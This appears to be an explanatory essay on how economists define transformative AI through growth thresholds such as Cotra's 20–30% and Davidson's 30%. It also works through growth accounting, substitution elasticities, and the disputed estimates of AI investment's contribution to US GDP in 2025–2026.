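# Measuring transformative AI by its effect on economic growth

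## What a growth rate measures and how a growth model works

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world would match or exceed that of the industrial revolution. Because that standard is vague, some economists and forecasters define AI as transformative if it makes the economy grow several times faster than it does now. The world economy currently grows about 3% a year. Davidson (2021) asked whether the rate could reach 30% in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Other writers use different thresholds. Growth has some appeal as a measure because governments already publish it and it sums effects across every industry. But a claim such as "AI will bring 15% growth" is easy to misread if it doesn't specify what would grow and for how long.

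### What GDP counts

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Only final goods count, so the flour in a loaf of bread isn't counted separately from the loaf. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's glossary entry *Gross domestic product (GDP)* also describes the total as value added, meaning everything that firms and government produce minus what they use up in producing it. GDP also equals total spending on household consumption, investment, government purchases, and exports, minus imports. Gross world product (GWP) is GDP for the whole planet, where exports and imports cancel. Davidson writes GWP as population times average income, which works because money spent on output becomes somebody's income.

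Nominal GDP values output at each year's prices. If a bakery sells 100 loaves at $4 one year and 100 loaves at $5 the next, its nominal output rises 25% even though it sells no more bread. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes. BEA's *GDP Education* (2020) reports that US real GDP grew 2.9% in 2018. The distinction matters for dramatic growth forecasts because a country can reach 15% nominal growth through inflation alone.

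Real output can also rise because there are more people. For small rates, growth in total output is roughly population growth plus growth in output per person. Output per person is the part that tracks living standards. The longest steady record of output per person comes from the United States, which economists often use to represent the "frontier", the richest and most technically advanced countries. *The Facts of Economic Growth* puts US GDP per person at around $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014, a nearly 17-fold rise, or about 2% a year. World output grows a little faster because population is rising and poorer countries are catching up.

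Most arguments about AI and growth take this 2% trend as their baseline, including Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics, transistors and the internet all arrived during this period without visibly changing the growth rate. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), from the economics blog Conversable Economist, infers from Jones's work that perhaps the economy needed all those inventions just to keep growing at 2%. If so, a technology can be enormously important without changing the growth rate. The trend isn't universal, though, since growth has been less steady in England and Western Europe and was far slower everywhere before industrialisation.

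### Doubling times

An economy growing at a yearly rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm and g is written as a decimal (0.02 for 2%).

| Yearly growth | Years to double | Size after ten years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35.0 | 1.2 |
| 3% | 23.4 | 1.3 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |

Davidson illustrates the bottom row with the electrification of British and American factories and homes, which ran from about 1880 to 1950. At ten times the pace, it would have taken seven years.

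Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential. The doubling time stays the same, and the growth appears as a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis. Growth is superexponential when the rate itself keeps rising, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. An economy that grows 2% a year for thirty years ends up 1.8 times its starting size. If it instead grows 2% a year in the first decade, 4% in the second and 8% in the third, it ends up 3.9 times its starting size. A forecast of 15% growth might mean that the rate levels off at 15%, or that it reaches 15% one year and then climbs much higher, which would be a very different outcome.

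### Productivity and growth accounting

To explain why output grew, economists first ask how much the inputs to production grew. *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' methods handbook, defines two ratios for this. Labour productivity is real output per hour worked. It rises when workers get better machines or become more skilled, or when firms find better ways of doing things. Total factor productivity (TFP) is real output divided by a combined index of labour and capital, where capital includes equipment, buildings, software and accumulated research. TFP growth is therefore output growth minus the growth of measured inputs.

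The method goes back to the economist Robert Solow, who in 1957 wrote output as

Q = A × f(K, L)

where K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. From this he derived the growth accounting formula:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

The shares are each input's share of income, and they sum to one.

The US figures for 2025 in BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) illustrate the calculation for private business outside farming. Capital input grew 2.7% and labour input grew 1.1%. Hours worked contributed 0.4 points of the labour growth, and a more skilled and experienced workforce contributed most of the rest. The published rates fit shares of about three-eighths for capital and five-eighths for labour, which give combined input growth of 1.7%. Output grew 2.6%, so the remainder, TFP growth, is 0.9%. BLS publishes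 0.8% because it calculates TFP growth before rounding. Labour productivity rose 2.2%, of which BLS attributes 0.9 points to more capital per hour, 0.4 to the changing workforce and 0.8 to TFP.

The residual includes more than technology, though people often call it that. It also includes gains from better management, economies of scale and the movement of workers from weak firms to strong ones. The formula assumes competitive markets, in which each input earns what it adds to output, and constant returns to scale, so that doubling all inputs doubles output. The residual also varies from year to year. US TFP grew 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025, compared with an average of 0.9% a year since 1987.

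### Level effects and growth effects

Suppose AI makes everyone who does cognitive work 30% more productive, and cognitive work makes up 60% of the value the economy adds. Total output then rises by 18%, the product of the two. *Machines of mind* (Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023) uses this example and justifies the multiplication with Hulten's theorem, which holds that in competitive markets a productivity gain in one sector raises total output by the size of the gain times the size of the sector. Spread over ten years, the 18% adds 1.7 percentage points to annual growth, according to Axios' *What AI means for growth, incomes and inflation* (2023). The gain is a level effect, meaning that after the ten years output stays 18% above the path it would otherwise have followed but grows no faster than before.

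A growth effect raises the yearly rate for as long as it lasts. The same three economists imagine productivity growing at 2% a year until the people behind that growth, such as scientists and the managers who put new methods into practice, become 20% more productive, which raises the rate to 2.4%. They admit that business cycles would usually hide the difference in any single year. The gain also builds slowly. After ten years the economy would be only about 4% larger than without the boost, and it would take roughly 42 years to overtake the one-off 18% gain. After a century the economy would be close to 50% larger.

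Which kind of effect AI will have depends on what sort of invention it is. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) use the light bulb as their example of a pure level effect. It made workplaces more productive as it spread, but the gains stopped once every workplace had one. The electric dynamo raised productivity for longer because it prompted further inventions, such as factories laid out without belts and shafts, and each brought a gain like the light bulb's. The microscope improved research itself. They find features of both the dynamo and the microscope in generative AI. Forecasts often overlook their caveat that the existing growth trend already includes the contributions of earlier information technology, which are fading. AI has to make up for that decline before it raises growth above the trend, so one can't simply add 1.7 points to the historical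 2%.

### A growth model in three steps

Growth accounting takes the inputs as given. A growth model explains where they come from, and a basic one needs only three equations. The first turns inputs into output:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, which Solow called Q. The exponent α measures how strongly output responds to capital. A common textbook value is one third, which means that 1% more capital raises output by about 0.33%. Economists call this form Cobb–Douglas.

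Capital comes from investment. Each year the economy invests a share s of its output and loses a share δ of its capital to wear and obsolescence:

change in K = s × Y − δ × K

Technology comes from research. A simple version is

growth rate of A = c × R / A^β

where R is research effort, c is a constant, and β measures how much harder the next advance becomes as technology improves.

The first two equations can't sustain growth in output per person by themselves, because capital has diminishing returns. When the number of workers stays fixed, each added machine contributes less than the last. An economy with one worker and A equal to 1 might invest 24% of its output each year while 6% of its capital wears out. With 8 units of capital, its output is 2 (the cube root of 8). Investment and wear are both 0.48, so capital stops growing. If the investment share doubles to 48%, capital rises to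 about 22.6 units and output to about 2.8, and then both stop growing again. Doubling the investment share therefore has a level effect of 41% on output.

Davidson illustrates diminishing returns to capital with laptops. The first billion good laptops, given to the people who would benefit most, would raise world output noticeably. Once there are ten billion, another billion would add very little, because a laptop needs somebody to use it. The argument changes if AI systems can use the laptops, and much of the modern literature on explosive growth starts from that possibility.

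With ordinary workers, only a rising A keeps output per person rising decade after decade. Davidson (2021) states in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that this is a general property of the standard models economists use for long-range projections. Better technology also makes new machines worth buying, so some of the growth that BLS credits to capital in its growth accounts would not have happened without better technology.

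The limit on machines does not apply to ideas, because people can share ideas without using them up. A thousand workers need a thousand computers, but a single new idea can make any number of people more productive, as Jones (2024) points out in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. But finding new ideas has its own diminishing returns. When β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth, and the research effort has to keep expanding just to hold the rate steady. This fits Davidson's observation that over the past 80 years or so, the number of researchers grew exponentially while income per person grew at a constant rate. With β above zero, a one-off improvement in research also speeds growth up only for a while and then fades into a level effect, so the faster rate in the 2.4% example would not last, although Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek say it would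 continue "in perpetuity".

A lasting acceleration needs a feedback loop in which extra output funds more research, which raises output again. If the loop more than offsets diminishing returns, growth becomes superexponential.

### When one input runs short

The Cobb–Douglas equation assumes something about how well capital can substitute for labour. The elasticity of substitution measures this as the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If butter becomes more expensive, a baker can switch much of the recipe to margarine, so the elasticity between them is high. Extra flour can't make up for missing yeast, so the elasticity between those two is close to zero.

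Cobb–Douglas fixes the elasticity at exactly 1. A more general formula lets it vary. With two equally weighted inputs it reads

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

and σ is the elasticity (at σ = 1 the formula turns into Cobb–Douglas). Start with one unit of each input, then multiply capital by 100 and leave labour alone. With an elasticity of 2, output rises about 30-fold. At 1 it rises 10-fold. At 0.5 it doesn't quite double, and no amount of capital, however large, could take it past 2. Long-run growth follows the same pattern. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), piling up capital can sustain growth without any technical progress if the elasticity between capital and labour is above 1, while below 1 growth eventually stops unless technology keeps making labour more productive.

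The idea applies to tasks as well as to inputs. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that production consists of many tasks with an elasticity well below 1 between them, so the slow ones hold back total output. They call these tasks weak links; others call them bottlenecks. Computing is the standard example. A desktop machine today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but Jones observes that nobody is 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide what to compute. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, according to Conversable Economist. If software has a weight of 0.02 in the formula above instead of one half, and the elasticity stays at 0.5, an unlimited supply of free software raises total output by about 2%.

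## Choosing the growth rate that counts as transformative

The term "transformative AI" started out with no growth rate. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used it for AI that precipitates a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was explaining the priorities of Open Philanthropy, which later published Davidson's report, and he wanted a term that didn't depend on whether machines resemble human minds. Because the historical comparison leaves a lot to judgement, he added a longer definition that AI can meet in any of three ways:

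- It could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that brings about such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or earned over half of the world's wages.
- It is a technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, and becomes the main driver of such a transition.

A new weapon could change civilisation without speeding up economic growth, so a growth threshold leaves out part of what Karnofsky had in mind.

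Many economists still compare AI's effects to the Industrial Revolution without specifying a growth rate. In July 2026, sixteen Nobel laureates joined other economists and AI researchers in a public statement on AI and the economy (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Its three points, printed in Fortune (2026), include the possibility of a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution over a much shorter time, but no growth rate.

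### From a historical comparison to a number

Economic growth during the industrial revolution was slow by modern standards. In the data Davidson uses, GWP growth first passed 0.3% a year around 1400 and 3% only shortly after 1900. Growth rates in 1800 were lower than today's, so AI that matched them would not speed up the economy. The size of the acceleration, about tenfold, is a better historical benchmark.

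Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in a draft report as AI that drives GWP to grow at roughly 20–30% a year. Davidson set the threshold for "explosive growth" at 30%, whatever its cause. He wanted to know whether economics gave strong reasons to dismiss Cotra's forecasts. If economics showed that GWP would keep growing at 3% until 2100, transformative AI in her sense could not arrive this century. A numerical threshold is much easier to test against economic evidence than a definition such as "comparable to the industrial revolution".

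Ten times today's growth is 20% if the base is frontier economies' 2% growth in output per person, or 30% if it is the 3% growth of gross world product (GWP). Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* uses the growth rates of today's frontier economies as its base.

*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) uses TFP growth instead. According to Wladawsky-Berger's blog (2025), it defines transformative AI as AI that increases TFP growth "by at least 3 to 5 times the historical averages". This presumably means three to five times the old rate, although an increase *by* three times would literally make growth four times as fast. US TFP growth has averaged 0.9% a year since 1987, so the threshold would be 2.7–4.5% a year.

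Those figures are not comparable with GDP growth until one adds the investment that better technology brings. In the Cobb–Douglas equation with an exponent of one third on capital,

growth of output per worker = TFP growth + ⅓ × growth of capital per worker

If capital per worker eventually grows as fast as output per worker, output per worker grows 1.5 times as fast as TFP. The threshold is then about 4–7% a year, far below Cotra's.

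A threshold of three times historical TFP growth also depends heavily on which historical average one uses. Wladawsky-Berger (2024) gives TFP growth of 1.5% a year for the decade after the mid-1990s, during the internet boom, and about 0.4% since 2005. Three times 0.4% is only 1.2%, a threshold that the internet boom would have passed, as would 2024, when US TFP grew 1.5%. Three times the internet-boom rate is 4.5%, which is much harder to meet.

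In a 2025 podcast interview, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed companies' announcements that they had reached artificial general intelligence and said that the real benchmark would be the world economy growing at 10%.

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test of how abruptly growth accelerates. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires average growth of 18.9% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

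"Slow" takeoff here can include very rapid acceleration. Suppose the growth rate doubles every year, from 3% to 6%, 12%, 24%, 48%, 96% and then 192%. By the end of the 48% year, output has multiplied 2.2 times in four years, so a four-year doubling is complete before the first one-year doubling, which happens in the 192% year. A fast takeoff would look more like growth of 3% a year followed by a sudden jump to 120%. Christiano's test is therefore more useful for telling whether ordinary economic statistics would give some years of warning than for deciding whether a given growth rate is transformative.

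Some writers use "transformative" much more loosely. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, cite a 2016 report from the consulting firm Accenture that forecast "a transformative effect on growth", meaning a doubling of growth rates in developed countries up to 2035. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) separates three levels of transformative AI and compares the middle one with electricity. Like electricity, AI could reach that level without visibly changing the growth rate. Open Philanthropy warned in a note that it meant something far larger than people usually mean by "transformative technologies".

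The table compares the definitions. The rates for Accenture and for Brynjolfsson and colleagues are converted from the multiples they use, taking 2% growth in output per person and 0.9% growth in TFP as baselines.

| Source | What has to happen | Yearly growth | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | A transition like the agricultural or industrial revolution | None given | None given |
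| Accenture | Growth in developed countries doubles | About 4% | 18 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | TFP growth reaches 3–5 times its historical average | TFP 2.7–4.5%; output per worker about 4–7% | 17 to 11 for output per worker |
| Nadella | World output grows at 10% | 10% | 7.3 |
| Christiano (slow takeoff) | A four-year doubling of world output comes before a one-year doubling | 18.9%, then 100% | 4, then 1 |
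| Cotra | AI drives GWP growth to 20–30% | 20–30% | 3.8 to 2.6 |
| Davidson (explosive growth) | GWP growth exceeds 30% | Over 30% | Under 2.6 |

### What else the definition has to settle

Single countries have sustained growth rates that would be extraordinary for the world. China's economy grew by roughly 10% a year for about three decades from the late 1970s, largely by adopting methods and machines that richer countries already had. World growth also lags behind a boom in one country. If a country that produces a quarter of world output grew 30% a year while everyone else grew 3%, world growth would start just under 10% and take about seven years to reach 20%, by which time that country would produce over 60% of world output. A forecast of explosive growth in the United States could therefore come true years before GWP met Cotra's definition.

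The choice between total output and output per person matters most for low thresholds. With population growing 1% a year, 4% growth in total output means 3% growth per person, a quarter less. If total output grows 30% a year, the same population growth makes little difference.

A definition also needs to specify how long the growth has to last. An economy that shrinks by 10% has to grow 11% to recover, so a single year above 10% could follow a bad recession and involve no new technology. The length of time also matters when a forecast gives a total gain. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an extreme scenario in which GDP is 32% higher by 2030, which works out at 7.2% a year over four years or 5.7% over five. If the 32% is measured against the GDP that the economy would otherwise have reached, that growth comes on top of the ordinary rate.

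Cotra's wording requires AI to drive the growth, so we have to decide how much of the growth to attribute to AI. If growth rises from 3% to 10%, AI added seven percentage points only if growth would have stayed at 3% without it. Building data centres also adds to GDP as investment, even before the AI inside them makes anyone more productive. A TFP threshold removes much of this effect by subtracting the contribution of capital, but TFP also rises for reasons unrelated to AI. In an earlier draft of their agenda, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal suggest that economists develop methods to isolate AI's contribution to output growth. They also doubt that any one indicator will have a sharp threshold for transformative AI.

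The largest disagreement is over whether AI must cause the growth or only be capable of causing it. Karnofsky's short definition requires an actual transition. His longer definition is mostly about what AI systems can do, and he notes that systems able to do research unaided might still work alongside human scientists. *The Economics of p(doom)* defines transformative AI as algorithms that let machines do every economically valuable task better than people, and that would fully automate human labour "if implemented". The paper treats growth of 20–30% a year as a possible consequence, because output might come to grow as fast as the stock of computing power. Under this definition, transformative AI could exist while GDP still grew at 2%, perhaps because firms were slow to adopt it or governments restricted its use.

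Even the same economists switch between the two approaches. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek say they asked participants at a September 2025 conference to assume that transformative AI already existed. They described it as a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. It means millions of AI systems that match or surpass the brightest people in virtually all cognitive fields and work 10 to 100 times faster. Assuming the technology made sense because its effect on growth was one of the questions for the conference, and a definition that included fast growth would have answered it in advance.

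Capability definitions are difficult too, because the tasks people do keep changing. In their draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a proposal to set the bar at AI that can do 80% of human tasks in 80% of jobs. They point out that machines have probably taken over more than 80% of the tasks people did in 1800. Growth never came close to 20% during those two centuries. Karnofsky fixes the list of tasks by using the jobs of 2016, but ordinary automation might also take over most of those tasks given enough time.

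### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) illustrate fast change by imagining the developments of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925 and the first moon landing in mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb comes only about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. They argue that AI is likely to produce a comparable acceleration, with a century of technological development in less than a decade. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei made a similar prediction for biology and medicine, which he called the "compressed 21st century". He expected AI to fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in those fields into five to ten years.

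If these predictions applied to GDP, the economy would grow as much in ten years as it normally does in a century. At 2% a year, output grows by a factor of 1.02^100, or 7.2, over a century. Doing the same in ten years requires growth of 1.02^10 − 1, or about 22% a year, because each year has to contain ten ordinary years of growth. At 3% a year, output grows 19-fold over a century, and matching that in ten years requires about 34% a year. The 22% rate is within Cotra's range but below Davidson's threshold, while 34% exceeds both.

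The choice between them depends partly on how population growth is treated. If one point of the world's 3% growth comes from population and two from output per person, technology advancing ten times faster would speed up only the two points, since AI doesn't make the population grow faster. Output per person would grow about 22% a year and total output about 23%. The 34% figure assumes that population growth also speeds up tenfold, which neither prediction implies.

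Even the 22% figure depends on investment keeping up with the technology. Over an ordinary century of 2% growth, capital per worker also rises about 7.2-fold. If all the century's technology arrived in ten years and capital per worker stayed the same, output in the Cobb–Douglas equation would rise by 7.2 to the power of two thirds, which is 3.7-fold, or about 14% a year. Actual growth would probably fall between 14% and 22%, because richer economies would invest more but couldn't build a century's worth of factories, power stations and houses at once.

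The technical progress would also be uneven. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in fields that researchers can advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science. They expect smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, such as in drug development, which is central to Amodei's prediction. Institutions can add delays. For example, a key US meeting on authorising Pfizer's COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results.

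Total growth can therefore stay well below all the higher thresholds even if one field makes a century's worth of progress in much less time. If an industry that made up a tenth of the economy grew 22% a year while the rest grew 2%, total growth would start at 4%.

### Eight per cent for five years

Suppose AI raises world growth to 8% a year for five years, after which growth returns to 3%. Output grows 47% over the five years instead of 16%, which leaves it about 27% higher than it would otherwise have been. No previous technology has raised world output by anything like this much in so short a time.

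The boom meets Accenture's standard while it lasts, if developed countries share in it. It doesn't meet Nadella's, Cotra's or Davidson's. Output rises 36% in four years, but Christiano's test requires it to double in that time.

Whether a boom in which output grows 8% a year meets the TFP threshold depends on what drives the growth. Assume that capital's share of income is one third, labour grows 1% a year, and the historical rate of TFP growth is the US average of 0.9%. If capital also grows 8% a year, the growth accounting formula gives TFP growth of 8 − 2.7 − 0.7, or about 4.7%. This is about five times the historical rate and meets the threshold. If a rush to build data centres and robots makes capital grow 18% a year, TFP growth is only 8 − 6 − 0.7, or about 1.3%, which is too low to meet it.

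Whether a 27% gain counts as transformative under Karnofsky's short definition is a matter of judgement. The gain is very large, but it is a level effect, whereas industrialisation permanently raised the world's growth rate. His longer definition could give a different answer, because AI that could do most of the jobs of 2016 at the same cost as human workers would qualify even if nobody had used it and growth had stayed at 3%.

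## Testing national accounts for an effect of AI

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Output rose about 1.1% in the quarter itself, and the annual rate is what that pace would produce over a full year. Business investment in information processing equipment, which includes the computers in data centres, grew at a rate of 37.4% in the government's first estimate for the quarter, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). The AI boom clearly contributed to growth, but economists have reached very different estimates of how much because the calculation takes several steps, which they handle differently.

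### Building AI and using it

A new data centre counts towards GDP as investment even if nobody uses it. When a law firm pays for an AI system to draft contracts, the fee is a cost of producing legal services, like flour for a bakery, so GDP rises only if the firm produces more or better legal work. Growth from building AI therefore appears as investment, while growth from using it should mostly appear as higher productivity.

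Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If spending on data centres rises from 1% of GDP to 2% in a year, it adds roughly one percentage point to that year's growth, before any adjustment for imports. If it then stays at 2%, it adds almost nothing the following year. Barclays economists had this possibility in mind when they suggested that the 2025 boost "may well be the peak", according to Advisor Perspectives (2025), but Bloomberg Economics expected the boost to grow in 2026.

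The national accounts have no line for AI, so economists pick categories that include a lot of AI spending. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by economists at the Federal Reserve Board, adds up spending on software, data centres, power facilities, and computers and related equipment. Each category also includes things unrelated to AI, such as ordinary office computers. Company accounts have the same problem. Amazon spends more on property and equipment than any other technology company, but servers and networking gear made up only about a third of the property and equipment it owned at the end of 2025. Much of the rest was for warehouses and deliveries.

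Technology investment's share of growth depends on which categories are counted. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, calculates that it made up 50.2% of US growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026 if he includes all information processing equipment, software and data centres. The share falls to 44% if he includes only computers, related equipment and software. Neither figure subtracts imports.

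### Imports and the argument over 2025

Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre in the United States, including $60 million on servers made in Taiwan. The accounts add $100 million under investment and subtract $60 million under imports. The remaining $40 million is what people and firms in the United States produced. The subtraction removes foreign output that was included in the investment figure. It doesn't mean that the imports shrank the economy, though economists often call it a "drag".

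The adjustment is large because AI depends heavily on imported hardware. AI-related products rose from 15% of US imports in 2023 to 23% in 2025, according to research by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

The best-known high estimate for 2025 comes from a post on X by Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard. He wrote that information processing equipment and software were only 4% of GDP but accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of the year, and that "GDP excluding these categories grew at a 0.1% annual rate in H1" (quoted in Tom's Guide, *AI contributed 'basically zero' to the US economy last year*). Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025, the phrase used in the Tom's Guide title. He explained that "most AI equipment is imported" (quoted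 in Futurism).

The two claims differ mainly because Hatzius subtracted imports from the investment and Furman did not. They also cover different periods, and Furman's categories include a lot of spending unrelated to AI. The quarterly data that the Federal Reserve published with the note by Soto and colleagues show how much each choice matters. The table averages the quarterly contributions in these data. It calculates the share of growth from the rates in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026), which are 0.1% for the first quarter of 2025 and 4% for the second.

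| What counts as AI's contribution | Points of growth, first half of 2025 | Share of growth, first half of 2025 | Points of growth, all of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, computers, data centres and power | 1.0 | 49% | 0.8 |
| The same, minus net imports of computers | 0.8 | 37% | 0.5 |
| The same, also leaving out software | 0.25 | 12% | 0.2 |

Leaving out software lowers the estimate at least as much as subtracting computer imports. Furman's 92% is higher than any share in the table because he used a broader category of equipment and the government has since revised growth in that half-year upwards. Hatzius's zero is close to the 0.2 in the last row, and the gap might be smaller if more imports were subtracted. Soto and colleagues scale down computer imports to allow for those that consumers buy, so they may subtract too little if companies buy most of the expensive servers.

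Other estimates fall in between. Rubinton and Patro (2026), of the St. Louis Fed, used data up to the third quarter of 2025 in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*. Gizmodo reports the St. Louis Fed's result as 39% of growth. Bloomberg Economics estimated a net contribution of about one percentage point in the first half of the year. According to ColoradoBiz, economists at Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase estimated contributions as low as zero.

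Some economists think that official statistics miss part of the AI boom. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* estimates that AI investment added 0.4 points to officially measured growth in 2025 and would have added 0.6 if BEA had captured all of it. Goldman Sachs analysts, working from company revenues, estimated in 2025 that AI had added $160 billion to US output since 2022, or about 0.3 points of growth a year. They estimated that only $45 billion of this, or about 0.1 points a year, appeared in GDP, as Fortune (2025) reported. Goldman's "basically zero" therefore describes AI's effect on GDP as the government measures it, and the bank's estimate of the true effect was larger.

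These estimates are safer to compare in percentage points than as shares of growth. In the last quarter of 2025, the Federal Reserve's estimate of AI's net contribution to growth was 0.14 points, the lowest of the year. But GDP grew only 0.2%, so AI's share was about 70%. In the second quarter, the estimated contribution was 1.0 points, but its share was about 25%.

### Choosing a path without AI

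Even if we measured AI investment perfectly, we wouldn't know how fast the economy would have grown without it. Platypus Economics, a newsletter, points out that the workers and capital would have gone to other uses, and that interest rates and electricity prices might have been lower. Furman's 0.1% is therefore not an estimate of growth without AI.

One way to construct such a world is to extend an old trend. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* estimates what GDP would have been if spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment had kept growing as it did from 2011 to the third quarter of 2022. Actual GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was 0.2–0.3% larger than this estimate, which amounts to about 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year over nearly three years.

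A baseline is especially important for software. In the Federal Reserve data, software investment contributed an average of 0.32 percentage points to growth in 2022, almost all of it before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November, and 0.31 points in 2025. Counting the whole 2025 contribution as an effect of AI would include growth that software was already producing. For the whole group of categories, net of computer imports, the contribution rose from 0.34 points in 2022 to 0.52 in 2025, an increase of only 0.18. The increase is 0.34 points with 2024 as the baseline, because software investment was weak that year, but the AI boom had already started by then.

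BEA's *Research Spotlight* describes a paper by Highfill and Samuels that also starts from 2022, because Google searches suggest that public interest in AI took off that year. This is a reasonable date for generative AI, but any baseline becomes less trustworthy over time. Soto and colleagues warn that comparisons with a pre-2023 trend will gradually pick up the effects of other changes in the economy.

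### Productivity, the business cycle and revisions

Growth from using AI should raise output per hour worked. In the third quarter of 2026, US labour productivity outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, with output up 3.7% and hours up 0.1%, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Over the whole year, productivity rose a more ordinary 2.1%, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

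Productivity often jumps when demand picks up, because firms can sell more before they hire more people. It's therefore better to compare whole business cycles. Productivity has grown 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the cycle from 2007 to 2019. But about three of the nearly seven years in the current cycle came before ChatGPT was released, and the previous cycle began with a financial crisis, which makes it a low baseline.

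TFP growth has not improved similarly. The latest yearly figure, for 2025, is slightly below the average since 1987. The whole-economy accounts that BEA (2026) compiles with BLS run only to 2024 and show TFP growth of 0.60–0.66% a year in every period they report.

Comparing industries helps to separate the effect of AI from forces that affect the whole economy. Soto and colleagues sort industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Information, finance and professional services have high exposure, while construction, hospitality and transport are among those with low exposure. In their data, productivity growth in the high-exposure group averaged 3.1% a year from early 2007 to early 2023 and 4.8% over the next three years, an increase of 1.6 points. In the low-exposure group it rose from roughly zero to 0.9%, an increase of 0.8 points. Productivity growth therefore increased about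 half as much in industries where AI should have had very little effect as it did in the highly exposed ones.

The other half could be an effect of AI, or the exposed industries might have pulled ahead anyway, since they had been growing faster for years. Soto and colleagues cautiously conclude from their chart that the three groups' trends have been fairly consistent over time.

Revisions are another source of error. BEA raised its estimate of growth in the second quarter of 2026 from 1.5% in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) to 2.2% in *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). It raised its third-quarter figure from 3.4% to 4.3%. These revisions of 0.7 and 0.9 points are about as large as the net contribution of AI investment in the first quarter of 2026, which Soto and colleagues put at 0.73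 points. BLS also raised its estimate of second-quarter productivity growth from 1.4% to 2.1%. It will probably raise its third-quarter estimate of 3.6% as well, because it published that estimate before BEA revised GDP upward.

Gross domestic income is one check on GDP, since it measures the same activity by adding up what people and firms earn. It grew at a rate of 4.4% in the third quarter, so the revised GDP growth rate of 4.3% is at least not an oddity of the spending data.

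### The productivity J-curve

Productivity growth can be weak even if AI is useful, because firms usually have to change how they work before they benefit from a new technology. A company with 100 employees might assign ten of them to rebuild its procedures around AI for a year. If it sells 10% less as a result and hours worked don't change, its measured productivity falls 10%. The company has also produced new procedures and trained staff, which are valuable, but the national accounts don't count these as output the way they count a new building.

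The next year the ten employees return to their usual jobs, and with the new procedures the company sells 15% more than it did at the start. Measured productivity rises 28%, from 90% of its original level to 115%. The accounts now overstate productivity growth, because some of the gain is a return on the earlier year of work. That work was never recorded as capital, so growth accounting attributes the whole gain to TFP.

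Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve in a 2021 paper, after a line that dips before it climbs. Measured productivity growth is too low while firms are rapidly increasing their unmeasured investment, and too high later, when they mostly benefit from earlier investment. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson adjusted for unmeasured investment connected with computer hardware and software, and found that US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official statistics implied.

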